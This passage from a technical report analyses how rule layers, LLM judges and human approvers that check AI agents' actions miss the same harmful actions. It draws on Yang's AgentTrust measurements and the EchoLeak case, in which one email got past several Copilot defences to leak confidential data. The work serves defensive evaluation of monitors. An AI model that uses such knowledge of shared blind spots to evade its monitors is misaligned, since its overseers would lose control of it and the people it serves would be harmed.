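| Most engines that missed the same program on one day | 14 | 31 |

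An engine or group "caught everything" if it never missed a program on any day. The results are good evidence that adding an engine from another maker helps, though the benefit was smaller in the later study.

Neither study calculated φ, but the last row of the table is strong evidence against independence. None of the 35 engines in the later study missed more than 1.3% of what it scanned, yet up to 31 of them missed the same program. That would almost never happen if their errors were independent. A few programs were probably very hard for almost every engine to detect.

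Combining engines from different makers helped even with the hard cases. Bishop and colleagues looked at the 160 programs that the engines missed most often and found that the engines struggled with different ones and took different lengths of time to start detecting them. A combination is therefore exposed to a program only until one of its engines detects it.

The studies don't show how many false alarms this protection would cause, because neither included harmless files. In the later study, a group needed at least 32 engines to be certain of catching everything. If any one of them could block a file, their combined false alarms might block a lot of harmless software. Majority voting would reduce these false alarms. In the 2012 data, more than 34% of the possible groups of 27 or 29 engines caught everything by majority vote, but in the earlier data the share never exceeded 6% for a group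 of any size.

Measurements like these can also go out of date quickly. During the 23 days of the later study, one engine stopped detecting 139 programs, probably because its detection rules changed. Any such change can affect which cases two detectors both miss, even if their individual miss rates stay nearly the same.

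## Do a rule layer and an LLM judge fail independently?

The antivirus engines in those studies all matched files against known signatures, whereas a rule layer and an LLM judge use quite different methods. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, published in October 2026, Yang measured how often the two miss the same harmful action, using a layer of 174 rules and four judges. The judges were three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and GPT-5.5.

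All five detectors gave verdicts on the same 1,119 labelled actions from the three AgentTrust collections: the original 300 cases, the 630 written later and the 189 in the cloud set. The correct verdict is "block" for 560 actions, "allow" for 379 and a warning for the other 180, which the study leaves out. Nobody adapted the actions to get past this stack.

The judges received the text of each action but not the short description that comes with it. When Yang gave the descriptions to an additional judge, DeepSeek, its misses on the cloud set fell from seven to none. The descriptions revealed too much of the answer, a problem that can also affect other tests of detectors on annotated data.

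The study counts "review" as a stop in its lenient scoring and as a miss in its strict scoring. Under lenient scoring, the rules missed 75 of the 560 harmful actions (13.4%), while Haiku and Opus each missed 59 (10.5%).

| Pair | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7.9 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |

Opus missed 9% of the actions that the rules missed and 11% of those that the rules caught, so the rules' misses barely predicted Opus's. Haiku's misses predicted them much better, as Opus missed 49% of the actions that Haiku missed and 6% of the rest.

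The two judges together let through about four times as many harmful actions as the rules and Opus together, even though each judge is more accurate than the rules. Someone choosing detectors by their individual scores would therefore have picked the pair that misses more harmful actions.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses these results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning how many independent layers would give the same protection. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, their geometric mean is g = √(p₁p₂), and

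n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

In other words, n is the power to which g must be raised to give the joint miss rate. Two independent detectors have a joint miss rate of g², so n = 2. For the rules and Opus, g = √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third as much as an independent layer would. For the rules and Opus, n is slightly above 2, which means the pair missed slightly fewer actions than independence predicts, but the difference is less than one action.

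The lowest possible value of n is not always 1. If the detectors overlap as much as they can, the joint miss rate equals the smaller of the two miss rates, which gives a floor of

n_floor = ln(min(p₁, p₂)) / ln(g)

The floor for n rises as the two miss rates move apart. It is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus, whose miss rates are equal, and 1.06 for the rules and Opus. The study also includes a much weaker set of rules that missed 85.7% of the harmful actions. Its floors with the judges are between 1.83 and 1.88, so a value of 1.9 for one of these pairs would look like near-independence but be barely above the floor. It is therefore more useful to measure how far n lies between its floor and 2. For Haiku and Opus it is 32% of the way, and for the rules and Opus it is slightly more than 100%.

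The same formula works for larger stacks if g is the geometric mean of all the layers' miss rates. Four independent layers would have n = 4.

| Stack | Equivalent layers (strict) | Floor (strict) | Missed by all, strict (of 560) | Missed by all, lenient (of 560) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | 7–14 | 2–10 |
| Two Claude judges | 1.22–1.32 | 1.05–1.15 | 35–53 | 29–49 |
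| GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.34–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 27–32 | 5–6 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 | 5 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 | 2 |

On the strict count, the rules combined with any one judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. On the lenient count, this was true only when that judge was GPT-5.5.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between pairing the rules with a judge and pairing two judges. On the strict count, Yang's 95% intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the 560 actions, run from 1.67 to 2.53 for the rules with a judge and from 1.16 to 1.55 for two judges. But within any single collection, most of the intervals overlap. The value for the full stack is also imprecise because it depends on only two joint misses.

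### A judge from another company

A stack of judges might do better if they came from different companies. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge have slightly higher values than pairs of Claude judges, but Yang puts little weight on this because the GPT-5.5 verdicts are older and nobody recorded the date, the settings or the exact model version.

DeepSeek provides a cleaner test because Yang sent it one action at a time and recorded which model answered each request. On the 431 harmful actions in the 630-case and cloud collections, pairing DeepSeek with each of the other four judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers on the strict count, about the same as pairing two Claude judges. Pairing DeepSeek with the rules gave 1.83. The lowest of the judge pairs was DeepSeek with GPT-5.5, although different companies made them.

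Earlier research on language models in general also found shared errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models make correlated errors even when different companies built them, but the correlation is substantially higher among models from the same company and among accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, a second judge will add less as judges improve.

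Using judges from different companies may still help a little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of written work, two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of 150 known errors, while one review each by two different models found 56.7%. The mixed pair still found fewer errors than independent reviewers would have. Yang's results are compatible with a similar benefit for judges of actions, but one much smaller than the benefit of adding rules.

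### Independence is not usefulness

A detector that blocked 10% of actions at random would be independent of every judge, but it would catch only 10% of the harmful actions a judge missed and would also block 10% of all harmless actions. The number of equivalent layers doesn't show this weakness, because it scores each pair of detectors relative to their own miss rates.

On the cloud set, the rules come uncomfortably close to this. They missed 46 of its 87 harmful actions. The published correlations and joint counts imply that on the lenient count the four judges made nine misses there between them, and that the rules caught only two of the nine. On the other two collections the judges made 212 misses, of which the rules caught 191. (An action that several judges missed counts once for each judge.)

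The protection in the headline result therefore comes almost entirely from two collections that one person wrote along with the rules. A person who writes both the rules and the test cases will tend to think of the same dangers for both. The patches Yang made after looking at the 630 cases don't explain the result, since they changed the verdict on only one of the 344 harmful actions in that collection.

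Yang first concluded that rules plus a judge beat two judges, but withdrew the claim after checking each collection separately. Rules plus a judge did significantly better in all 12 comparisons on the strict count for the 630 cases, but did better in only one of the 12 on the cloud set.

#### Better rules that added nothing

The extra cloud rules from Yang's second AgentTrust paper lowered the rule layer's overall miss rate by about 20%, catching 17 to 19 more harmful actions depending on how "review" counts. Nearly all of these actions were in the cloud set, and every judge had already caught all of those. Adding the rules therefore didn't change the number of actions in that set that both the rule layer and any given judge missed.

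The better rules looked less independent of the judge than the old ones. On the cloud set, the number of equivalent layers for the rules with GPT-5.5 fell from 1.75 to 1.61 on the lenient count. The new rules caught actions that the old rules had missed but the judge had already caught, so shared misses made up a larger proportion of the remaining misses. The rules and judge together still let through exactly the same actions as before. Someone trying to maximize equivalent layers would therefore have rejected a harmless improvement, while anyone going by the rule layer's accuracy would have overvalued it.

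The much weaker set of rules, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions, still caught nine cases that the judges missed. Yang concludes from this only that a detector's own accuracy does not predict what it will add to a stack. The cloud rules added nothing, but that result covers only one set of rules, and other additions might do better.

#### Rules or a fourth judge

The comparison most favourable to rules is between adding rules and adding a fourth judge to a group of three. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted how many more harmful actions each addition would stop. The totals across the four groups were 86 for the rules and 22 for the fourth judge on the strict count, and 31 and 21 on the lenient count.

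The 86 cases count some actions more than once. On the strict count, all four judges missed 19 actions. The rules caught 17 of these, and each of the 17 is counted four times in the total. If each action is counted once, the rules add 35 actions and the fourth judge adds 22. On average, a group of three judges let through about 25 harmful actions. Adding the rules would cut this to three, and adding the fourth judge would cut it to 19.

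This is a large advantage, and rules also take much less compute to run. But the advantage was measured on the pooled data, so it depends on how well the rules cover the actions being checked.

Related work on security finds less benefit from adding rules. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested a fixed filter that undoes disguises in security records. By itself, the filter caught all 50 disguised records with no false alarms. Putting it in front of an LLM-based check raised the number of malicious records caught from 189 to 190 out of 200, because the LLM alone caught nearly all the disguised ones. Similarly, in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), LLM-based tools found most of the software security flaws that traditional scanners found.

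#### What happens to false alarms

Rules and judges can also make different mistakes on harmless actions. The 630-case and cloud collections include 246 harmless actions, and the rules raised false alarms on 17 of them. Each of the four main judges raised a false alarm on at most one of those 17. Under the any-block rule, combining the rules with a judge would therefore produce nearly as many false alarms as the sum of their separate totals.

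DeepSeek was an exception. It raised 17 false alarms, as many as the rules did, and six were the same ones. All six were harmless commands in the cloud set that looked like theft or probing. The overlap helps in an any-block stack, because it reduces the total from 34 false alarms to 28. However, six cases from one judge are little evidence.

### When "review" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 returned "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. The Claude judges each did so on 2 to 17, and the rules on 3. GPT-5.5's results depend heavily on whether the study counts those verdicts as stops.

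| | "Review" counts as a stop | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its error correlation with the other judges | 0.15–0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Equivalent layers with a Claude judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |
| Harmful actions it adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

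Yang presents these as five conclusions that reverse, which is a strong word for some of them, such as the drop from 21 added actions to 13. But all five change in the same direction, because the lenient count favors the judge that defers most often. Without it, GPT-5.5 goes from the most accurate judge by a wide margin to an ordinary one, and its joint misses with Haiku rise from six to 31, even though no verdicts change.

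The right count depends on the person who receives the "review" verdicts, and the study had no such person. If reviewers stop a share r of the harmful actions they see, GPT-5.5's miss rate in percent is

9.8 − 8.4r

Careful reviewers could bring it close to 1.4%. If reviewers did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, it would be 8.7%, much closer to the strict figure. Reviewers' performance may also depend on their workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests pile up, but only in a simulation with 125 actions.

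*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence that combines rules with later checks. If every flag counts as a catch, the full defence caught 94.8% of attacks, compared with 61.1% for a rule engine that made final decisions by itself. But it referred 68.5% of all traffic for review. Few organisations could have people review two thirds of what their agents do, so few would reach 94.8% in practice.

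If a "review" verdict on a harmful action counts as a stop because somebody will look at it, the false-alarm rate should also account for "review" verdicts on harmless actions, since they make the agent wait.

### The model that answered was not always the one requested

In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Claude Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud set, compared with 50% in the 630-case collection and 32% in the original 300.

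Before collecting the data, Yang had planned to use only the model version that answered most batches, expecting version changes to be rare. Doing so would have removed half of the harmful actions and left only 18 in the cloud set, so Yang kept all the batches, disclosed the change of plan and checked each version separately. The rules' errors were almost uncorrelated with those of either version (φ was 0.05 with Opus 5 and −0.07 with Opus 4.8).

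A safety measure may explain the change of model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, requests that look like offensive cybersecurity work may go to Opus 4.8 instead. That would fit the cloud set, which involves stolen credentials and copied databases. But Anthropic also tells users that a notice appears whenever this happens, and in 36 of the 50 batches Yang found no sign of a switch in the transcript, only in a field that records the model for each call. The study does not infer a cause.

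A switch like this could affect a company's real checks as well as an experiment. The company may test one judge but then depend on another for the actions that look most dangerous.

A judge's error rates can still change when its recorded version stays the same. Yang collected new verdicts from the three Claude judges with the versions fixed, and compared them with an older set that listed the same versions. Opus 4.8 missed 72 harmful actions, up from 48 in the older set. Sonnet 4.6 raised 76 false alarms on the 379 harmless actions, up from six. The two sets of requests differed in their instructions and in how they delivered the cases, which apparently changed the results.

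The difference between the pairs hardly changed. With the fixed versions, the rules and a judge amounted to between 1.88 and 2.18 equivalent layers on the strict count, and two judges to between 1.20 and 1.37. The individual miss rates are fragile, but each time the judges shared far more misses with each other than with the rules, which is probably the strongest evidence in the study.

### Why this does not establish independence

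A small study can find no correlation even when a substantial one exists, so Yang also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any correlation large enough to matter. The tests used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action when the rules miss it, divided by the odds that it misses an action when the rules catch it. The ratio is 1 if the judge and the rules fail independently. To pass, a pair's 90% interval had to lie entirely between 0.5 and 2.

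No pair passed the test for independence on the lenient count. The interval for the odds ratio between the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so a miss by the rules might cut the odds of a miss by GPT-5.5 to about a third or raise them tenfold. Three of the four pairs had so little data that they would have failed even with a measured odds ratio of exactly 1. On the strict count, the rules and Sonnet passed at first but failed after the usual correction for testing four pairs.

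A second test required φ to be below 0.30, a threshold taken from an earlier measurement of defences against jailbreaks. All four pairs that combined rules with a judge passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio of 8.5 shows they are plainly not independent. Yang had planned in advance to check the test this way and discarded it because it passed that pair.

#### Mixing the collections

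The near-zero correlation also depends on pooling the three collections. On the lenient count, the four pooled odds ratios for the rules with each judge range from 0.72 to 2.19. When Yang compared actions only within each collection, the ratios rose to between 1.74 and 3.96, all above 1, although none is statistically significant.

This is probably because the rules made most of their misses on the cloud set, where the judges made very few. This difference between sets cancels out a slight tendency for the rules and judges to miss the same actions within each set. The two methods may really have opposite weaknesses, which would make combining them useful. The difference may also come partly from how the cloud set was filtered. Yang kept only actions on which an LLM and a human annotator had agreed, and these are probably easier than average for an LLM judge.

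Within collections, the odds ratios for pairs of judges range from 7.5 to 43, so these pairs still differ from pairs of rules and a judge. But an organisation whose agents mostly do one kind of work should expect somewhat more overlap between rules and a judge than in the pooled data.

#### A test set from another team

All three collections come from the AgentTrust project, and Yang also built the rule system. As an outside check, the study ran the rules and the three Claude judges on shell commands from *RedCode*, a public benchmark by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024). They wrote risky Python programs, used language models to vary them, and had GPT-4 translate them into shell commands. They removed five of their 25 scenarios because these did not work in shell.

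Every detector missed most of the 558 cases that all the judges completed. The rules missed 431 (77%), and the judges missed between 336 and 407 (60% to 73%) on the strict count. Pairs of rules and a judge were 43% to 49% of the way from the floor, where misses overlap completely, to independence. Pairs of judges were only 11% to 19% of the way. The rules are still more independent of the judges than the judges are of each other, as before, but they are no longer close to fully independent.

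Some of these misses are debatable. Guo and colleagues took about half of their original scenarios from a catalogue of programming weaknesses, so the scenarios include badly written code as well as commands that do immediate damage. Yang treated every case as one that should be blocked, and counted a warning as a miss. If a rule layer and a judge both allow a piece of sloppy code, it isn't clear that both are wrong, but the case still raises their measured correlation.

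Even so, this is the only test here on actions from outside the project, and it gives the least favourable result. When Yang compared only cases of similar difficulty, the rules still had a detectable correlation with Opus, but not with the other two judges.

#### How much comes from difficulty

Judges may miss the same actions because some actions are hard for any detector to catch, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because the judges share a specific weakness. Yang tried to separate these causes by scoring each action's difficulty by how many other detectors missed it. For each pair of judges, the study then estimated how much difficulty could explain the joint misses beyond those expected if the judges failed independently.

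The share explained by difficulty ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on the count and how difficulty was measured. Measuring difficulty using the other two judges gave 53.9% on the lenient count and 61.8% on the strict one. Adding the rule layer to the measure lowered these to 31.8% and 48.1%. The rules' misses contain little information about what judges find hard, so including them adds noise to the measure. We can't tell from the data which figure is right, and the unexplained share may reflect a poor measure of difficulty rather than a shared weakness.

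Yang also tested whether disguised commands are especially likely to fool several judges at once. They got past two judges together less often than other actions of similar difficulty, though the narrower version of the test involved at most three joint misses.

### Choosing and testing layers

Yang advises choosing detectors that work by different methods, then testing the whole stack. Correlations and equivalent layers help with the choice, but they don't predict how much harm the finished stack will let through. Measuring that requires running every detector on the same labelled actions and counting what each one adds.

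The first part of this advice has a narrow basis, because the study tested only text patterns and general-purpose chat models. It did not test permission lists, systems that track where data came from, or small classifiers trained for the purpose. A permission list may well have different blind spots from a pattern-based rule layer, but the study did not measure how they relate to a judge's.

Estimating the joint miss rate takes a lot of data. The rules and Opus both missed seven of 560 harmful actions, and even with that many actions, the true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. An organisation with 50 recorded incidents could find out whether its rules catch anything that its judge misses, but it could not estimate a joint miss rate of 1%.

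Yang also says that anyone who publishes such a test should report results under both ways of counting "review", unless they know what reviewers will do with the actions they receive. They should also record which model answered each call.

The cloud rules suggest that a team that already has a rule layer and a judge would gain more by finding which of the judge's misses a rule could catch than by writing rules for actions the judge already blocks.

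## Why different detectors miss the same actions

In Yang's study, pairs of judges missed the same actions more often than chance would predict, and the difficulty of the actions explained about a third to three fifths of that excess. Some of the rest probably comes from similarities between the models. Detectors can also miss the same action because none of them receives the fact that makes it harmful, or because they all rely on the same failed component.

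### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this similarity in nine language models from seven companies. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair in 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two further sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though identifying the best judge requires labelled data.

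To express how much such a panel is worth, Kohli uses a formula from survey sampling. If k votes are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/k. If the average correlation between pairs of votes is φ̄, the variance is larger, at σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ̄)/k. The effective number of votes, n, is the number of independent votes whose average would vary just as much:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

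For the nine judges, φ̄ was 0.391, so n = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ̄, so any number of judges this similar would be worth at most about 2.6 votes.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used a larger panel at Amazon to check labels on product listings. They gave each of seven models three versions of the instructions, which makes 21 judges, and found an average error correlation of 0.36:

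n = 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 21 / 8.2 ≈ 2.6

Nine judges with the same correlation would already be worth 2.3 votes, so the other 12 add only about a quarter of a vote.

The formula describes averages, so it is a guide to majority votes but not to the any-block rule, which fails only when all the judges are wrong at once. In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong at once 5.1% of the time. Two independent judges with the panel's average error rate would both be wrong on 10.5% of the pairs, and three would all be wrong on 3.4%. By this measure too, the nine judges were equivalent to between two and three independent ones.

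Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones, and the three most similar pairs all consisted of judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions left n almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, lowering n to 1.94.

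*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports the same conclusion with far more models. On one of its two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement must occur because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture by about 8, so most of the agreement beyond chance needs another explanation.

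Questions that people find hard explain little of the correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among sentence pairs on which the human annotators had disagreed to a similar extent. Shuffling removes every link between the judges except this kind of difficulty, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. However, a question that is easy for people may still be hard for language models in general, and the test would count the resulting shared errors as similarity between the judges. This distinction matters little when choosing a second judge, because another language model will probably struggle with the same question either way.

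The judges shared a tendency to find contradictions where people found none, which accounted for about half of the errors on the pairs that all nine got wrong. Judges of actions could also share a tendency, such as treating a vague request as consent, and adding more such judges would not correct it.

The agent's own model also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested nine judges on answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). If the same is true of actions, a judge may be most lenient when the agent has misread a request in the way the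 judge would have. This still needs checking, because the study tested exam answers.

### When a panel of learned detectors still pays

Combining judges this similar still corrects some of their individual mistakes. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, the majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and none of the 21 judges did better alone. Panels of three were right more often with three different models (91.8%) than with one model given three sets of instructions (89.9%).

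However, the comparison favours the majority vote. For 89% of the listings, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without human review because the majority had agreed with it. A judge that disagreed with the majority on one of those listings was marked wrong even if it was right. An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and found 12 wrong. All 21 judges had agreed on 100 of those 400 listings, and none of the errors were among them.

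Unanimity was much less reliable in Kohli's study, where 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. The tasks differed, and the unanimous verdicts in the Amazon audit also matched a label that came from how the listing had been written. Judges' agreement is stronger evidence that a verdict is correct when a separate source also supports it.

Hassan, Ni and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for learned ensembles in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*. They trained nine copies of Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, each on a different collection of malicious and harmless prompts. For each new prompt, a simple program chooses the copy that seems most suitable, using features such as the prompt's length and punctuation. The system then adds four more copies at random, averages the five scores and blocks the prompt if the average is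 above a threshold.

This stack, called BAGEL, missed 9.5% of malicious prompts and stopped 6.6% of harmless ones. The most suitable copy by itself raised fewer false alarms but missed far more malicious prompts, even when the experimenters specified which copy that was. Using all nine copies instead of five reduced misses only from 9.6% to 8.0%, and false alarms from 6.7% to 5.1%.

All nine copies started as the same model, so the differences between them came from their training data. The combination probably worked because each copy had learned about attacks that were rare in the others' training data. General-purpose judges have all learned from much the same text, so a new one is less likely to catch what the others miss.

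BAGEL checks prompts rather than agents' actions. Its error rates are also likely to be worse on unfamiliar attacks, because Hassan and colleagues took the test prompts from the same nine collections as the training prompts. Fomin's leave-one-out tests showed that this can make a classifier look much better than it is. The comparison also doesn't include a single copy trained on all nine collections, which might have done as well as the ensemble.

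### Facts that no detector receives

Even detectors with nothing in common can miss the same action if the fact that makes it harmful is missing from their input, as in Ray's paired cases. For example, the same upload command is routine if the destination is the team's private repository but a leak if the destination is public.

Let c be the share of harmful actions that look routine in everything the detectors receive, and suppose that both detectors allow them all. If the two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the remaining harmful actions, independently of each other, then

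joint miss rate = c + (1 − c)p₁p₂

With c = 5% and p₁ = p₂ = 10%, the joint miss rate is about 6%. Each detector alone misses 14.5%, so multiplying their miss rates would predict 2.1%. Ten such detectors together would still miss 5%, because the missing fact sets a minimum miss rate, as an allow rule at the front of the stack does.

More information reduces the misses that detectors share. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Before an upload, the classifier is now told whether the destination is public, private or trusted, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, it is told whether any exists.

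The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Neither result involved a second detector. The changes also included new rules about handling sensitive data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from those rules and how much from the new facts. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

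Detectors may also lack information about earlier actions. Reading a file of passwords and sending a file to an outside server may each be part of a legitimate task, but doing one after the other may be theft. A detector that examines each action separately could allow both. Yang's AgentTrust therefore has a component that records the session's actions and compares them, in order, with seven known sequences, such as data theft and the installation of malicious software. If enough steps match, it issues an alert and raises the risk rating. This gives the stack information that its other rules lack, but the seven sequences are also hand-written, and the component recognises no others.

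### One part behind several layers

Detectors that differ in design and input may still run on the same service. Suppose two judges each miss 1% of harmful actions, independently, while the service is working. The service is unreachable 0.5% of the time, and both judges then let actions run. By the formula above, with c = 0.5%, the joint miss rate is 0.51%, about 50 times the 0.01% rate without outages. If each judge had its own service, with the same amount of downtime but at unrelated times, the joint rate would be about 0.02%.

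Changing the default costs much less than running separate services. AgentTrust returns "review" when it cannot reach its judge, when the judge's answer is unreadable, or when the rule layer breaks down. Yang wrote 13 automated tests for these guarantees and two others, so that a programmer who accidentally removes a guarantee finds out before the change reaches users.

With this default, an outage adds no misses if reviewers stop the harmful actions sent to them. But in the example, 0.5% of harmless actions would also have to wait for review.

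A fail-safe default helps only when the software detects a failure. AgentTrust's rules and risk patterns both depend on the text-processing step that undoes disguises. If that step fails, they may both find nothing, and the software treats this as a clean result rather than an error and lets the action run. In the version that consults the judge only when the rules are inconclusive, the judge never receives such an action, so all three layers depend on that one step.

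Users could close the gap by changing the default for unmatched actions to "review", but a person would then be sent every harmless action that no rule matches.

It can also be hard to tell that two detectors share a part. On one of the leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. A company that used both as judges would have gained almost nothing from the second on those questions. Providers may also substitute one model for another, as when Opus 4.8 answered requests for Opus 5 in Yang's study. A stack that used those two as separate judges would sometimes get both verdicts from Opus 4.8.

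#### EchoLeak

In one well-documented case, a learned filter and two sets of fixed rules in a commercial product all let the same message through. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a single email from an outsider could cause Copilot to leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft.

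Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that the message got past a classifier trained to detect planted instructions, a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that limits where a page may load content from. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Copilot now also strips certain links and images out of incoming outside content. In its entry in the GCVE vulnerability database, Microsoft classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses.

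The three layers had quite different designs, and nothing suggests that they usually fail on the same emails. The researchers had looked for a message that would pass all three. EchoLeak therefore can't be used to estimate how often such layers fail together in ordinary use, but it shows that layers with different designs can still miss the same email.

Fixed rules can offer narrower guarantees. Microsoft (2025) prefers deterministic protections where possible because they can completely rule out a particular attack. But the guarantee applies only to what the rule covers, and both sets of rules here had a gap.

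The layers were also all protecting the same design, in which Copilot placed outsiders' emails and confidential files in the same context. Reddy and Gujral argue that keeping the two apart by default would have prevented the leak regardless of whether the filters worked. This approach is similar to that of FIDES and has a similar drawback, because Copilot would have to ignore some relevant emails. Reddy and Gujral's assessment is theoretical, since they worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack.

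### A person as another detector

Microsoft relies on the user's explicit consent where detection and blocking are not enough. A person who approves or rejects actions is also a detector, who misses some harmful actions and may make some of the same errors as the software.

Data from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers can be used to measure the overlap between the commands that people stop and those that auto mode blocks. During a coding session, each tester saw one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of them. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in this table are calculated from these counts by subtraction.

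| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode caught (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116), so they did worse on the commands where a second detector was needed. With only six catches, the true rate for missed commands could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. Anthropic does not state how many different commands the testers saw, and if many saw the same one, the result is even less certain.

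These counts give φ = 0.09, which is low partly because the two miss rates are so far apart that φ could not have exceeded 0.14. The overlap is about 62% of the way from independence to that maximum.

Under the any-block rule, adding the testers to auto mode would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. Even if the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught only about 16 of the 116. Their low catch rate therefore limited their usefulness more than the correlation between their errors and auto mode's did.

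Fatigue explains part of the testers' low catch rate. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue does not obviously explain the overlap in what people and the classifier missed, since a tired person is likely to approve all kinds of commands. A likelier reason is that some commands looked less dangerous to both, but the study did not test this.

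The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so a mistake would not have affected them. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study also comes from the company that sells auto mode.

Anthropic's data from real use suggests the same. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the harm.

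Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They can compare a plan with what they wanted. Users know what they meant by a vague request, which is information that a rule or a judge may lack. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had little of this knowledge, so the study may understate what a project's owner could add.

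## When detectors disagree: scanners for agent skills

Detectors that miss the same cases add little to one another. Even when detectors flag different cases, they may not cover each other's gaps. Scanners for agent skills are a good test of whether such disagreement helps, because studies keep finding that they rarely flag the same skill.

An agent skill is a package of instructions for a particular job, such as reviewing code, that the agent loads when a task needs it. The package may also contain scripts, which the agent can run with its own permissions. One harmful skill can therefore affect many later actions, so registries scan skills before users install them.

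### Three scanners on one registry

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. Three scanners examine its skills. Static analysis searches the text and code for fixed patterns, such as destructive commands and exposed passwords. VirusTotal scans the files with about seventy antivirus engines, which look for known malware. SkillSpector, from NVIDIA, uses rules and a language model to assess what the instructions would let an agent do.

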